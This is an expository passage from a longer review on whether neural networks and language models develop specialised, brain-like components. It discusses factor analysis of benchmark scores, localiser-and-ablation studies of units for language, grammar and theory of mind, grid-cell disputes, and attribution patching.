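Comparing circuits by their parts can make one mechanism look like several, or several look like one. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks overlapped even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and answering science questions. Some components may be necessary for every task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for one version of a task often failed on another version in the same model. A single model may therefore contain more than one mechanism for what we would call one ability, in which case it is a mistake to ask whether it shares "the" mechanism with a brain.

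If the components vary so much, it makes sense to look for something more abstract that stays the same. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, and *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) provides an example. In it, six language models from four families (GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) share a one-dimensional core for making verbs agree with their subjects. Each model has a single direction in its internal activity that researchers can adjust to push it towards "is" or "are". This is the widest agreement of all these results, since the models had different makers and designs, but it covers only one grammatical choice with two options.

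Two language models seem fairly likely to use broadly the same algorithm for a simple task, but the chance that a given neuron in one has a close match in the other is a few per cent. Nobody has a comparable figure for reasoning.

### Brain-like divisions in trained networks

These comparisons are all between artificial networks. Other researchers have trained networks on tasks that animals or people do and looked in them for an organisation already known from the brain. Han and colleagues cite two cases in which the networks developed specialised parts.

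Some regions of the human visual system respond much more strongly to faces than to other objects. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (2022), Katharina Dobs and colleagues trained image networks to recognise faces, objects or both. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognising faces, and networks trained only on faces were poor at recognising objects. Those trained on both developed separate systems for faces and objects, although nothing in their design required it. Other image categories also separated, to varying degrees.

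These networks learned from labelled pictures, not text, so they could not have picked up the division from human writing. That makes them better evidence than language models that a task itself can produce specialised parts. The result also fits the interference argument, because features that help recognise objects are apparently not much use for telling faces apart. The result doesn't show that the network's face system computes the same way as the brain's.

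In the second case, *Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks* (2019), Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another, on 20 tasks similar to those that neuroscientists give to animals. The tasks involved remembering, deciding, categorising and holding back a response. When a network learned them all together, its units could form groups that specialised in different processes. When it learned them one after another, with a technique to prevent forgetting, many units took part in a mixture of tasks. These less specialised networks were the ones that resembled recordings of cells in the prefrontal cortex. So the same tasks can lead to more or less specialisation depending on the order of learning.

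### The dispute about grid cells

The most striking and most disputed claim of this kind concerns grid cells. These are nerve cells that become active when an animal is at any of a set of places arranged in a regular triangular pattern across the floor. Many neuroscientists think they help an animal keep track of its position from its own movements.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a recurrent network to track its position. The network received its speed and direction and had to predict the activity of simulated place cells, each of which responds to one location. Some of its units developed a triangular pattern like that of grid cells. It seemed that any system that learned to track its position would arrive at the brain's solution.

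Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training many networks with different designs and settings. Most learned to track their position well, but few developed grid cells. Whether they did depended largely on how the researchers simulated the place cells. Grid cells appeared when each place cell was excited at its preferred location and inhibited in a ring around it, with suitable widths for both, but generally not when its activity simply faded with distance. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that modellers who already knew about grid cells had made choices that produce them.

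This criticism applies to any search for brain-like structure. If researchers adjust a network until it resembles the brain and publish only that one, we learn little about how often the task leads to that structure. To estimate that rate, we also need to know how many networks learned the task without resembling the brain.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022) that grid cells are a robust outcome. They argued that their earlier theory of when grid cells should form explained many of the failures. The team included Aran Nayebi and Daniel Yamins, who later wrote *Contravariance Theory*.

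Both sides accept that grid cells appear only under certain conditions, but they disagree about whether those conditions are natural or contrived. A theory that predicts when grid cells appear is more useful than a single network that has them, because researchers can check whether real place cells meet the theory's requirements. The conditions also mean that we can't predict grid cells from a network's ability to track its position alone, because we also need to know what form its output has to take.

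## Inferring internal parts from patterns of test scores

Looking inside dozens of networks takes a lot of work, whereas test scores for thousands of language models are already public. Some researchers therefore study the scores alone to find out which abilities belong together. Gall similarly concluded from people's uneven talents that music and mathematics have separate organs. The statistical version of this reasoning began in 1904, when the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

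### From scores to factors

Factor analysis starts with a table of scores that has a row for each person or model and a column for each test. The researcher calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, then looks for a few hypothetical quantities, called factors, that vary between people or models and could produce these correlations. A test's loading on a factor measures how strongly scores on the test depend on that factor. The researcher names each factor after what the tests with high loadings on it seem to have in common.

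*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) gives the basic equation as x = Lf + e, where x is one model's list of scores, f is how much of each factor the model has, L is the table of loadings, and e is the part of the scores that the factors don't explain.

Suppose a single factor has loadings of 0.9 on vocabulary, 0.8 on arithmetic and 0.7 on puzzles. The expected correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, which is 0.72 for vocabulary and arithmetic, 0.63 for vocabulary and puzzles, and 0.56 for arithmetic and puzzles. Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for vocabulary, 64% for arithmetic and 49% for puzzles, or 65% on average. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations. Principal component analysis, a related method, summarises all the variation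 in the scores, including chance error.

When there are several factors, more than one set of loadings fits the scores equally well, because a researcher can turn the factors much as a surveyor can turn the axes of a map without moving the towns. One set might give the factors "reading" and "reasoning", and another "overall ability" and "better at reading than at reasoning". Researchers usually choose the set that is easiest to interpret, which is sensible but does not show that the factors exist inside the systems.

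### One factor or three

In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, accounted for 82% of the variance. Language modelling covered predicting text and preferring grammatical sentences. It was only weakly correlated with reasoning (0.22), which looks rather like the brain's division between language and reasoning.

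With so few models, however, that correlation could plausibly have been anywhere from −0.14 to 0.53, and the three factors fitted the data poorly by the usual standards. The division might also be explained by instruction tuning, which is extra training in following instructions. The models that had received it tended to be better at reasoning but worse at language modelling. Such training teaches a model to answer questions instead of continuing any text it receives, so it could raise one score and lower the other even in a model without separate parts. The result is still some evidence that the abilities are separable.

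Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. They expected to find four factors from a leading theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects. But fitting these four factors produced negative variances, which are impossible. A general factor that affected every test, plus a smaller one for reading and knowledge, fitted much better. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. In people, it is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40–50% of the variance.

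Three studies from 2026 also found one dominant factor. Kearns used a set of reasoning puzzles. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used standard benchmarks, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that the largest factor accounts for |
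| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, with 31% and 17% for the other two |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of the variance that the tests share |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% (principal component) |

*One Capability or Many?* (2026) points out that the number of factors depends as much on the rule for keeping them as on the data. The same kind of rule indicated five factors in Kearns's data but only one in Ilić and Gignac's, where a single-factor model then fitted badly. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) reports three factors, for quantitative reasoning, practical common sense and resistance to popular misconceptions, but chose that number because it gave stable results.

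A factor can also reflect who trained the models. The research group Epoch AI combined 39 benchmarks into a single index, which predicted the individual scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* then looked at what remained after removing this general dimension, and named the main remaining pattern "Claudiness" after Anthropic's Claude models.

### Why a factor need not be a part

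In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed a model in which a general factor appears in test scores without a general ability causing it. For example, a mind might have 100 independent elements that vary in strength from person to person. Each test draws on a random 50 of them, and the score is the sum of their strengths. Any two tests then share an average of 25 elements (50 × 50/100). If all the elements vary equally, the correlation between two tests is the number of elements they share divided by the number each uses, so the expected correlation is 25/50 = 0.5.

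Ten such tests would yield a general factor accounting for about half of the variance, much as in people. But the chance that a given element contributes to all ten tests is (1/2)¹⁰, or less than one in a thousand. The expected correlation between tests in this model is the proportion of elements that each test uses. If each test used 73 of the 100 elements, the expected correlation would be 0.73, the average that Ilić and Gignac found. The high correlations between language models' benchmark scores could therefore mean that every benchmark draws on much of the network, rather than that the network has a powerful general part.

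Finding two factors can also be misleading. Suppose each reading test draws 50 elements from those numbered 1 to 70, and each reasoning test draws 50 from those numbered 31 to 100. Tests of the same kind would then have an expected correlation of 0.71, and tests of different kinds 0.41. A researcher would find two factors and might take them for two separate parts, although 40 of the 100 elements are available to both kinds of test.

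The mutualism model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, attributes the general factor to the way abilities develop. Abilities start out independent but help each other grow. For example, a child who reads well learns more from a mathematics textbook. In a simplified version with two abilities, the final level of each is its own potential plus a quarter of the other's final level. Someone with a potential of 4 in both reading and arithmetic reaches about 5.3 in both. Someone with a potential of 8 in reading and 4 in arithmetic reaches 9.6 and 6.4, so the second person is better at arithmetic despite having the same potential for it. If the two potentials are uncorrelated and vary equally across the population, the final abilities correlate at 0.47.

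Language models might develop similarly, because a model that has learned to follow complicated sentences can learn more from mathematical text. As Krakauer explains, both Thomson's model and mutualism accept the general factor as a summary of the scores but deny that it is a single cause of them.

The human brain also shows that a general factor in test scores need not come from a single part that does everything. People's scores produce a strong general factor, even though the brain's language and multiple demand networks are distinct.

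### Size, training and differences between models

Language models differ from one another far more than people do. The largest in the study by Burnell and colleagues had more than a thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly connection strengths) as the smallest. Suppose every model had one component for grammar and a separate one for arithmetic, and larger models had better versions of both. Grammar and arithmetic scores would then be strongly correlated across models, even though no component contributed to both.

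*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that one principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Within each model family, this component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Release date has a similar effect, and Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task.

These influences explain part of the general factor but probably not all of it. When Krakauer removed the average improvement over time, the main component's share fell from 90% to 77%. When Kearns removed the predicted effect of the number of parameters, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The number of parameters does not capture the amount or quality of the training data, however, so differences in training data may be an equally uninteresting cause of some of the remaining correlation.

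The general factor split into two large factors and a smaller one in a statistical model that included size, and Kearns concludes from this that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size. But it split almost the same way without size, once Kearns had transformed the scores to allow for their levelling off near the top and bottom of the scale, so the transformation seems to explain the split better than size does.

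Krakauer also looked for specialisation beneath the general component by subtracting it and correlating what was left. Difficult mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated at 0.59, while school mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at −0.80. Krakauer thinks that the negative correlations that persisted across periods probably reflect real divisions in how transformers compute.

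But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. It leaves each model with scores that roughly cancel out, so a model that is above expectation on some tests must be below it on others. With five tests of about equal weight, the remaining correlations have to average around −0.25 whatever the tests measure, and Krakauer's averaged −0.24. The differences between pairs of tests might still mean something, but 19 models are too few to tell.

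A more basic problem is that differences between models don't reveal the structure within one. Tall people tend to have long arms and long legs, so the two lengths are correlated even though arms and legs are separate parts. If every model had an equally good grammar component, grammar scores would hardly vary, and factor analysis could not detect the component. Kearns acknowledges that scores alone cannot establish causes and suggests intervening on the circuits behind an ability. Factor analysis can therefore support the claim that abilities are separable, but it can't establish that a model has specialised parts, and finding a single general factor doesn't rule them out.

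### Making the same mistakes

Individual mistakes can reveal more about a system's method than its average score does. Someone who answers 73 to 36 + 47 has probably added the columns and forgotten to carry the 1, whereas the correct answer, 83, would fit any of the three methods of addition described earlier. A shared mistake can therefore be evidence that two systems use the same mechanism, at least in outline. It doesn't show whether either system has specialised parts, because the same faulty step could happen in one component or across many.

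In a well-known example from reasoning, people are more likely to accept an invalid argument, such as "all flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers", if they believe its conclusion. They easily spot the same error in "all birds have lungs, cats have lungs, so cats are birds". In 2024, Andrew Lampinen, Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues reported that language models show similar content effects, reasoning more accurately when the logical answer agrees with what is generally true (cited in Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026, *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*).

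This is good evidence that neither people nor those models simply apply formal rules regardless of content, but much weaker evidence that they reason in the same way. Learning to predict text can lead a model to favour believable sentences whatever its method of reasoning, and the model may also have learned the bias from arguments that people wrote.

Haznitrama and colleagues found that people and models can fail at different parts of the same task. In one of their tests, the player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people scored 0.90 out of 1 on average from memory, and 0.98 when they could see their previous moves, so remembering was the hard part for them. The models always had a record of their moves, but several still scored close to zero on the harder version with images. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 in one comparison when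 the researchers added text to the images, although the text contained no new information.

Of the ten models tested, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had difficulty in the same conditions as people across the three tests. Haznitrama and colleagues take this as a sign that these two models share some structure with human cognition. The two were also the strongest models, so another explanation is that capable systems tend to fail only where the task itself is hardest.

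Differences in errors can also mislead. Image networks confidently label some pictures that look meaningless to people, which makes the networks' vision seem alien. Buckner describes an experiment by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone (2019) in which people had to choose from a list of labels, as the networks do, and could often guess the network's choice. Part of the apparent difference arose because people can normally say that a picture shows nothing.

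### Taking longer over the same problems

Psychologists have long used response times to study thinking, because a problem that needs more mental steps usually takes longer. Many recent language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and the length of this text is a rough equivalent of response time. In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (2025), Andrea de Varda and colleagues found that models wrote more on problems that took people longer. This was true both among problems of the same kind and when comparing different kinds of problem.

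The match shows that similar problems are hard for people and models, but a shared mechanism is only one possible reason. Multiplying two three-digit numbers the usual way takes nine single-digit multiplications, compared with four for two-digit numbers. A mechanical calculator and a person with a pencil would both take longer on the three-digit numbers if they followed this procedure, and so would many systems that use other procedures.

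Shah and colleagues add that the length of the text may depend on a model's style or on instructions about format. The written reasoning can also misrepresent how the model reached its answer, and in some cases researchers can read the answer from the model's internal activity before it writes any reasoning. Response times have a similar weakness, since people can be slow for reasons unrelated to the process under study.

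Shah and colleagues recommend testing cases where rival explanations make different predictions. For addition, one could compare 34 + 42 with 38 + 49. Someone who carries should find the second sum harder, because 8 + 9 requires a carry, while someone who rounds should find it easy, because 38 + 50 − 1 is 87. If people and a model both slowed down on sums that require carrying, but not on other sums with equally large digits, this would be much better evidence of a shared method than if both generally spent longer on hard problems.

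## Finding specialised units in language models with methods from brain imaging

Several teams have looked for the components of a language model that an ability may depend on, which test scores cannot identify. They use localisers, the tests with which neuroscientists find a person's language network. They can give a model the same sentences and non-words that a volunteer reads in a scanner, then ablate the units they find to check whether the ability depends on them.

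### The procedure

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran localisers on 18 models with up to 13 billion parameters. For language, the procedure has six steps:

1. Choose two sets of stimuli. They took 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words from a localiser designed for people.
2. Record the model's units as it reads each one. A unit here is one number in the vector that leaves a layer, not a neuron inside a feed-forward block. A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers has 131,072 units.
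3. Rank the units by how reliably they respond more to sentences than to non-words.
4. Take the top share, such as 1%, which is 1,310 units in this example.
5. Ablate these units by setting them to zero, and test the model's language.
6. Do the same with an equal number of random units.

The ranking uses a statistic called Welch's t, which is the difference between a unit's average responses to the two sets, divided by the uncertainty in that difference:

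t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is the average response to a set, s is the standard deviation and n is the number of stimuli. Suppose a unit averages 3 for sentences and 2 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. With 240 stimuli in each set, t is about 5.5. Another unit averages 3 and 2.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. Its t is about 11, so it ranks higher even though the difference between its averages is half as large.

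Every model has a top 1% of units, whether or not any of them are specialised, so the evidence for specialisation has to come from the ablations.

### Units for language

AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated language units in ten of the models. Switching off the top 0.125% lowered scores on three sets of language tests with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.8, compared with 0.1 for random units. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores, and 0.8 is large by convention. With 1% ablated, some models did little better than guessing on BLiMP, where guessing scores 50%:

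| Model | Intact | Language units ablated | Random units ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 85% | 51% | 84% |
| Gemma-2B | 81% | 52% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT2-XL | 83% | 75% | 82% |

Intact models continued "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but a Mistral model without its language units mostly repeated the word "fool".

The units also responded to new material much as the human language network does. They responded most to sentences and least to scrambled nonsense, and they responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code. Random units showed a different pattern.

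This is strong evidence that the units matter for language, but not that they matter only for language. Gemma-2B's score of 72% is an average over three random draws, and at least one of them probably included units that the model depends on heavily. If a few units are vital for everything a model does, disabling the units a localiser selects could cause severe damage just because they include those few.

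Some people with severe aphasia can still do arithmetic, so an obvious test is whether a language model keeps its other abilities without its language units. AlKhamissi and colleagues found no such dissociation between language and other abilities. They point out that language models receive every task as text, so a model without its language units cannot understand a question on any subject.

### Units for reasoning and theory of mind

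AlKhamissi and colleagues also adapted localisers for two other human networks. For the multiple demand network, they compared 100 hard sums, such as 151 + 192, with 100 easy ones, such as 7 + 15, and then tested the models on multiple-choice mathematics problems. For the theory of mind network, they compared ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated pictures, maps or written records. They then asked the models about characters who had or had not seen someone move an object.

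Of the ten models, only three showed signs of specialised multiple demand units, and four of specialised theory of mind units. The individual scores after ablating 1% of the units are even less tidy:

| Model and test | Intact | Localised units ablated | Random units ablated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Phi-3.5-Mini, mathematics | 40% | 32% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 49% | 40% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B, false beliefs | 79% | 64% | 70% |
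| Phi-3.5-Mini, false beliefs | 51% | 18% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, false beliefs | 82% | 77% | 47% |

In Qwen2.5-3B, ablating random units hurt performance as much as ablating the localised ones for mathematics, and far more for false beliefs. Phi-3.5-Mini's 18% on false beliefs is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Its score on characters who had seen the object move rose from 86% to 98%, so the model had probably started to name the object's real location whatever the character knew, which is a change in response bias more than a loss of ability. Falcon-7B scored 25% in mathematics even before ablation, the same as guessing among four options, so ablation could not reveal anything about its mathematical ability.

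Ten stories of each kind may be enough to find a brain network that neuroscientists already know, but they are very few for sorting through 100,000 units. Even if no unit distinguished the two kinds of story, about 1% would have a t-value above 2.55 by chance, so a researcher who selected the top 1% could end up with only chance results.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, gave these two localisers a more demanding test on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, which also accept images. The models had 3 to 90 billion parameters. The researchers ablated the top 1% of units, random units, and the units that were least active during the task. Ablating the least active units should have done little harm.

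Ablating the top units did not lower scores significantly more than ablating the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On one set of mathematics problems, ablating the least active units lowered scores significantly more than ablating the top units or random ones. On all three theory of mind tests, ablating units from the mathematics localiser also lowered scores more than ablating units from the theory of mind localiser.

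One likely reason is that a contrast removes whatever both conditions need. Comparing a car driven in the rain with the same car driven in dry weather would pick out the windscreen wipers but not the engine. Similarly, units that process digits or keep track of the question would be active during both hard and easy sums, so they would rank low even though the model could not calculate without them. The top-ranked units might merely respond to three-digit numbers. Jamaa and colleagues suggest using more varied stimuli and examining activity inside the layers as well as their output.

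So these localisers are unreliable for reasoning and theory of mind, at least in their present form. The models may still have specialised parts for both that the localisers miss.

### A larger search for theory of mind

Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used many more stories to test whether models rely on the same components for theory of mind and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony). They had GPT-5 write 1,400 stimuli modelled on four kinds of brain-imaging experiment.

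In the best-matched stimuli, the story stays the same and only the question changes. In one story, Nora means to offer Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch changes the offer to 1 euro and Ben angrily rejects it. One version asks what Ben believes about Nora, and the other asks how much money Ben ends up with. If a unit responds more to the question about belief, the story's characters and vocabulary cannot explain the difference.

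The team ablated up to 1% of the units in 20 models, leaving out any whose responses did not differ significantly between conditions. As a control, they ablated the same number of the least responsive units. Averaged over all models and localisers, ablating the theory of mind units lowered scores on both theory of mind and pragmatics by slightly more than the control ablation did. They estimated that a model scoring 70% on theory of mind would fall to about 64.5% without its theory of mind units and to about 65.9% without the control units.

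The result also depended on the localiser. Stories about false beliefs and about games produced most of the difference, but stories about what a speaker intends, which seem closest to pragmatics, did not produce it.

Ablating the theory of mind units harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow objects as their situation changes, about as much as it harmed theory of mind. In one of the stories, Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. To predict where Tom will look, a model must track both the keys and Tom's beliefs, so the units may support either ability. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their evidence for shared components suggestive. It is stronger evidence that some units matter for several tasks than that any units specialise in reasoning about other minds.

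### Units for grammar

Localisers are easier to design for grammar, because two sentences can differ in a single word. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical versions in seven models. They covered 67 points of English grammar, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each.

The team first checked whether the localiser gave consistent results by finding the top 1% of units separately with each half of the pairs. The two sets shared 63% to 95% of their units on average, depending on the point of grammar, against 1% expected by chance. The team then took only grammatical sentences and labelled a random half of them "ungrammatical". The overlap fell to about 1%, so the original units were not simply ones that stand out for any set of sentences.

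Ablating the localised units lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The effect ranged from 20.9 points in a Gemma model to 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. The team also tried ablating 0.5% and 5% of the units instead of 1%, and ablating localised units still did more harm than ablating random ones.

No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 points of grammar, which counts against a single set of units for grammar as a whole. The main overlap was between types of agreement: subjects with verbs ("the keys are"), determiners with nouns ("these keys"), and words like "herself" with the person they refer to. These types shared 15–23% of their units with one another, but only 6–8% with other points of grammar. Rules about quantifiers, which linguists also group together, shared about 2% of their units with one another, so a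 category that is useful for describing a language need not correspond to a part of the model.

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also tested whether the agreement units respond to any change of word. They replaced nouns and verbs with others of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but kept the sentence grammatical. Units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13%. This is only slightly less than the overlap between types of agreement, so sensitivity to changed words may explain some of the overlap between types.

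Agreement also stood out in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese. Across 57 languages, one multilingual model used more of the same units for subject–verb agreement in languages with similar syntax. Serbo-Croatian and Czech shared the most units, at 72%. Units for agreement therefore seem to be a real feature of these models, not just of one set of English sentences.

### Responding, being decodable and being used

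A unit responds to something if its activity changes when that thing is present. Information is decodable if a researcher can predict it from the model's activity, usually with a simple statistical model called a probe. The model uses the information if changing that activity changes what the model does. Information can be decodable without being used. For example, a passenger can read a car's speed from the speedometer, but holding the needle still would not slow the car.

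Localisers show that units respond to a kind of input, but not that the model relies on those units to process it. In the grammar study, ablating the units that responded more consistently to a point of grammar did not impair the model's performance on it more than ablating units that responded less consistently.

Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, tested several supposed parallels between brains and language models in 17 models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. The most consistent parallel was a map of the world. In every model, a probe could estimate a city's latitude and longitude from the model's activity as it processed the city's name, even for cities left out of the probe's training. The probe explained about 43–68% of the variation in these coordinates, and almost none when the team shuffled the coordinates between cities. This shows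 that researchers can decode location from a model's activity, but not that the model uses that information when asked for directions.

To test whether models use the information researchers can decode from them, Wu and colleagues changed the models' activity directly. They chose single neurons that responded strongly to a concept, such as Paris, and forced them to stay active. This made the output worse without making the concept appear. Adding a pattern spread over many units worked much better. With the Paris pattern, a story about a woman drinking coffee by her window gained a Parisian street and the Eiffel Tower. So a concept can affect a model's behaviour through a pattern of activity even when no single neuron can produce it alone.

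### Results that depend on how researchers choose the units

Some nerve cells in animals respond most to a particular number, and less to numbers further from it. Other research had suggested that activity in language models instead rises or falls steadily as the number grows. Wu and colleagues found that language models could seem to show either pattern, depending on the rule used to select units.

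Researchers gave each model the numbers from 1 to 40. The obvious test for number neurons, whether a neuron's activity correlates with the number, finds only neurons whose activity rises or falls steadily. A neuron that peaks at about 20 rises over the first half of the range and falls over the second, so its correlation is close to zero. When the team used a test that also allowed for curves, they found neurons with bell-shaped responses in every model, although the share of these among the top 30 neurons ranged from none in several models to 43% in one. A researcher who used only the first test might have reported a deep difference between models and brains that was due to the choice of statistic.

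Wu and colleagues found a similar problem when they looked for neurons specialised for Chinese and for English. They ranked neurons by an estimate of how much each one affected the model's predictions. Ablating the top Chinese neurons hurt performance in Chinese significantly more than in English in all 17 models, but ablating the top English neurons hurt English significantly more than Chinese in only five. This made it look as if most of the models had neurons specialised for Chinese but not for English.

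Wu and colleagues then ranked the neurons by how much more strongly they responded to one language than to the other, and repeated the test in nine models. Each language passed in seven of the nine. They describe this as a reversal of the asymmetry, although by this count the two languages came out equal. Either way, the claim that only Chinese has specialised neurons does not hold under a reasonable change of method, but the weaker claim that most models have some neurons that matter more for one language than for another still does.

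Comparisons between models have similar problems. After the team adjusted for the magnitude of each model's normal activity and chose the best layer and intervention strength for each model, the concept's effect was still present, but they could not detect a trend with model size. The effect had seemed to grow with model size in their earlier results, where they added patterns without this adjustment, so the same setting was a stronger intervention in some models than in others.

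### Models built to resemble the brain

Some researchers have deliberately made models more like the brain. AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, introduced Topo-Omni, a version of an existing model that handles text, images and sound. They gave every unit a position on a flat sheet, as if on the surface of the brain. They trained the model to give the same answers as the original while making neighbouring units respond alike.

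The sheet developed separate clusters for faces, scenes, speech, language and demanding tasks, and a less selective one for theory of mind. Suppressing the most face-selective units reduced face identification almost to zero but left identification of other categories largely intact. Activating face units made the model report faces in nearly every image.

Topo-Omni's training did not specify which categories to separate, so its face units are informative. But the clustering is not evidence of how ordinary transformers arrange themselves, because the training rewarded it directly. A version trained without this reward had units that matched human response profiles about as well. The preference for faces therefore did not depend on the spatial training, which mainly put units with similar preferences next to each other.

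*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), another project involving Badr AlKhamissi, pursues brain-like specialisation with a modular design. Because the designers built the modules in, such a model can show that this organisation is workable but not that an ordinary network would develop it unprompted.

Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models would benefit from separate mechanisms. A fair comparison between a spatially organised model and an ordinary one could show whether the organisation is useful, which bears on that suggestion. On a test that combined images, sound and text, Topo-Omni scored 43.8%, compared with 43.7% for the version without spatial training, so the spatial arrangement apparently neither harmed nor measurably improved performance.

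Building a network from separate parts also does not guarantee that the parts specialise in recognisable abilities. Command A+, a large mixture-of-experts model, has 128 sub-networks called experts and activates only a few of them for each token. The experts can look like modules when judged by which ones are active. *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) reports that most of this apparent modularity disappeared in a causal test the researchers specified in advance.

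### Controls to look for

Localised units often cluster in certain layers, and damage to some layers may be worse than damage to others, so a comparison with random units can mislead if the two sets are spread differently across layers. *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) controls for this by matching the number of neurons in each layer. Switching off 5,228 neurons linked to grammatical categories, about 1.1% of those in the model, changed the grammatical category of the next predicted word, for example from noun to verb, 41.2% of the time. Switching off the same number of random neurons in each layer did so only 3.6% of the time, a gap that differences between layers cannot explain.

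Other controls address different mistakes:

| Control | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Test the chosen units on new stimuli | The units stood out by chance |
| Shuffle the labels of the two stimulus sets | The same units stand out whatever the contrast |
| Match the stimuli in length and vocabulary | The units respond to longer numbers or unusual words |
| Ablate the least responsive units | The ranking does not track importance |
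| Replace activity with its average instead of zero | An unnatural value caused the damage |
| Choose the units by a second method | The conclusion depends on the selection rule |
| Check that the intact model beats guessing | There was no ability to lose |
| Test abilities that should survive | The ablation damaged the model in general |

When an argument relies on an analogy with the human brain, the most important control is to test abilities that should survive the ablation. Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran most of the other checks, including ablation with average values, but their main ablation experiment measured only the point of grammar used to select the units. It shows that the units matter for that point of grammar, but it doesn't establish whether the model needs them for anything else.

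Researchers comparing language and arithmetic could reduce the problem of verbal instructions by giving the model bare sums such as "59 − 13 =", much as Varley and colleagues did with their patients. A double dissociation between such sums and grammar would be much stronger evidence of specialised parts than a large drop on language tests alone.

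## Comparing the neurons that different tasks depend on

A localiser picks out units that respond to a kind of input, whether or not the model's answers depend on them. A more direct test for specialised parts is to estimate how much each component contributes to the right answer on each of many tasks, then check whether similar tasks depend on the same components. Hanna and colleagues did this for ten tasks and Han and colleagues for 46, and their conclusions seem at first to conflict.

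### From pairs of inputs to sets of neurons

Both teams used minimal pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ in one detail, which changes the right answer. For example, "The keys on the table" should be followed by "are", while "The key on the table" should be followed by "is". An arithmetic pair might be "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Because the two inputs are otherwise nearly identical, a neuron that behaves differently on them probably has something to do with that detail.

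The surest way to measure a neuron's contribution is activation patching, using its activity on the other input. But the models that Han and colleagues studied have 1.3 to 2.5 million neurons each, and testing them one at a time would take far too long. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all these swaps at once:

attribution = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × gradient

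The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer would change if the neuron became slightly more active. These are invented numbers for three neurons:

| Neuron | Activity on "keys" | Activity on "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Neuron A distinguishes plural from singular and affects the choice of verb, so it scores highest. Neuron B distinguishes them more sharply but hardly affects the verb. Neuron C strongly affects the verb but is equally active for both inputs, so it scores zero, even though the model might be unable to choose any verb without it.

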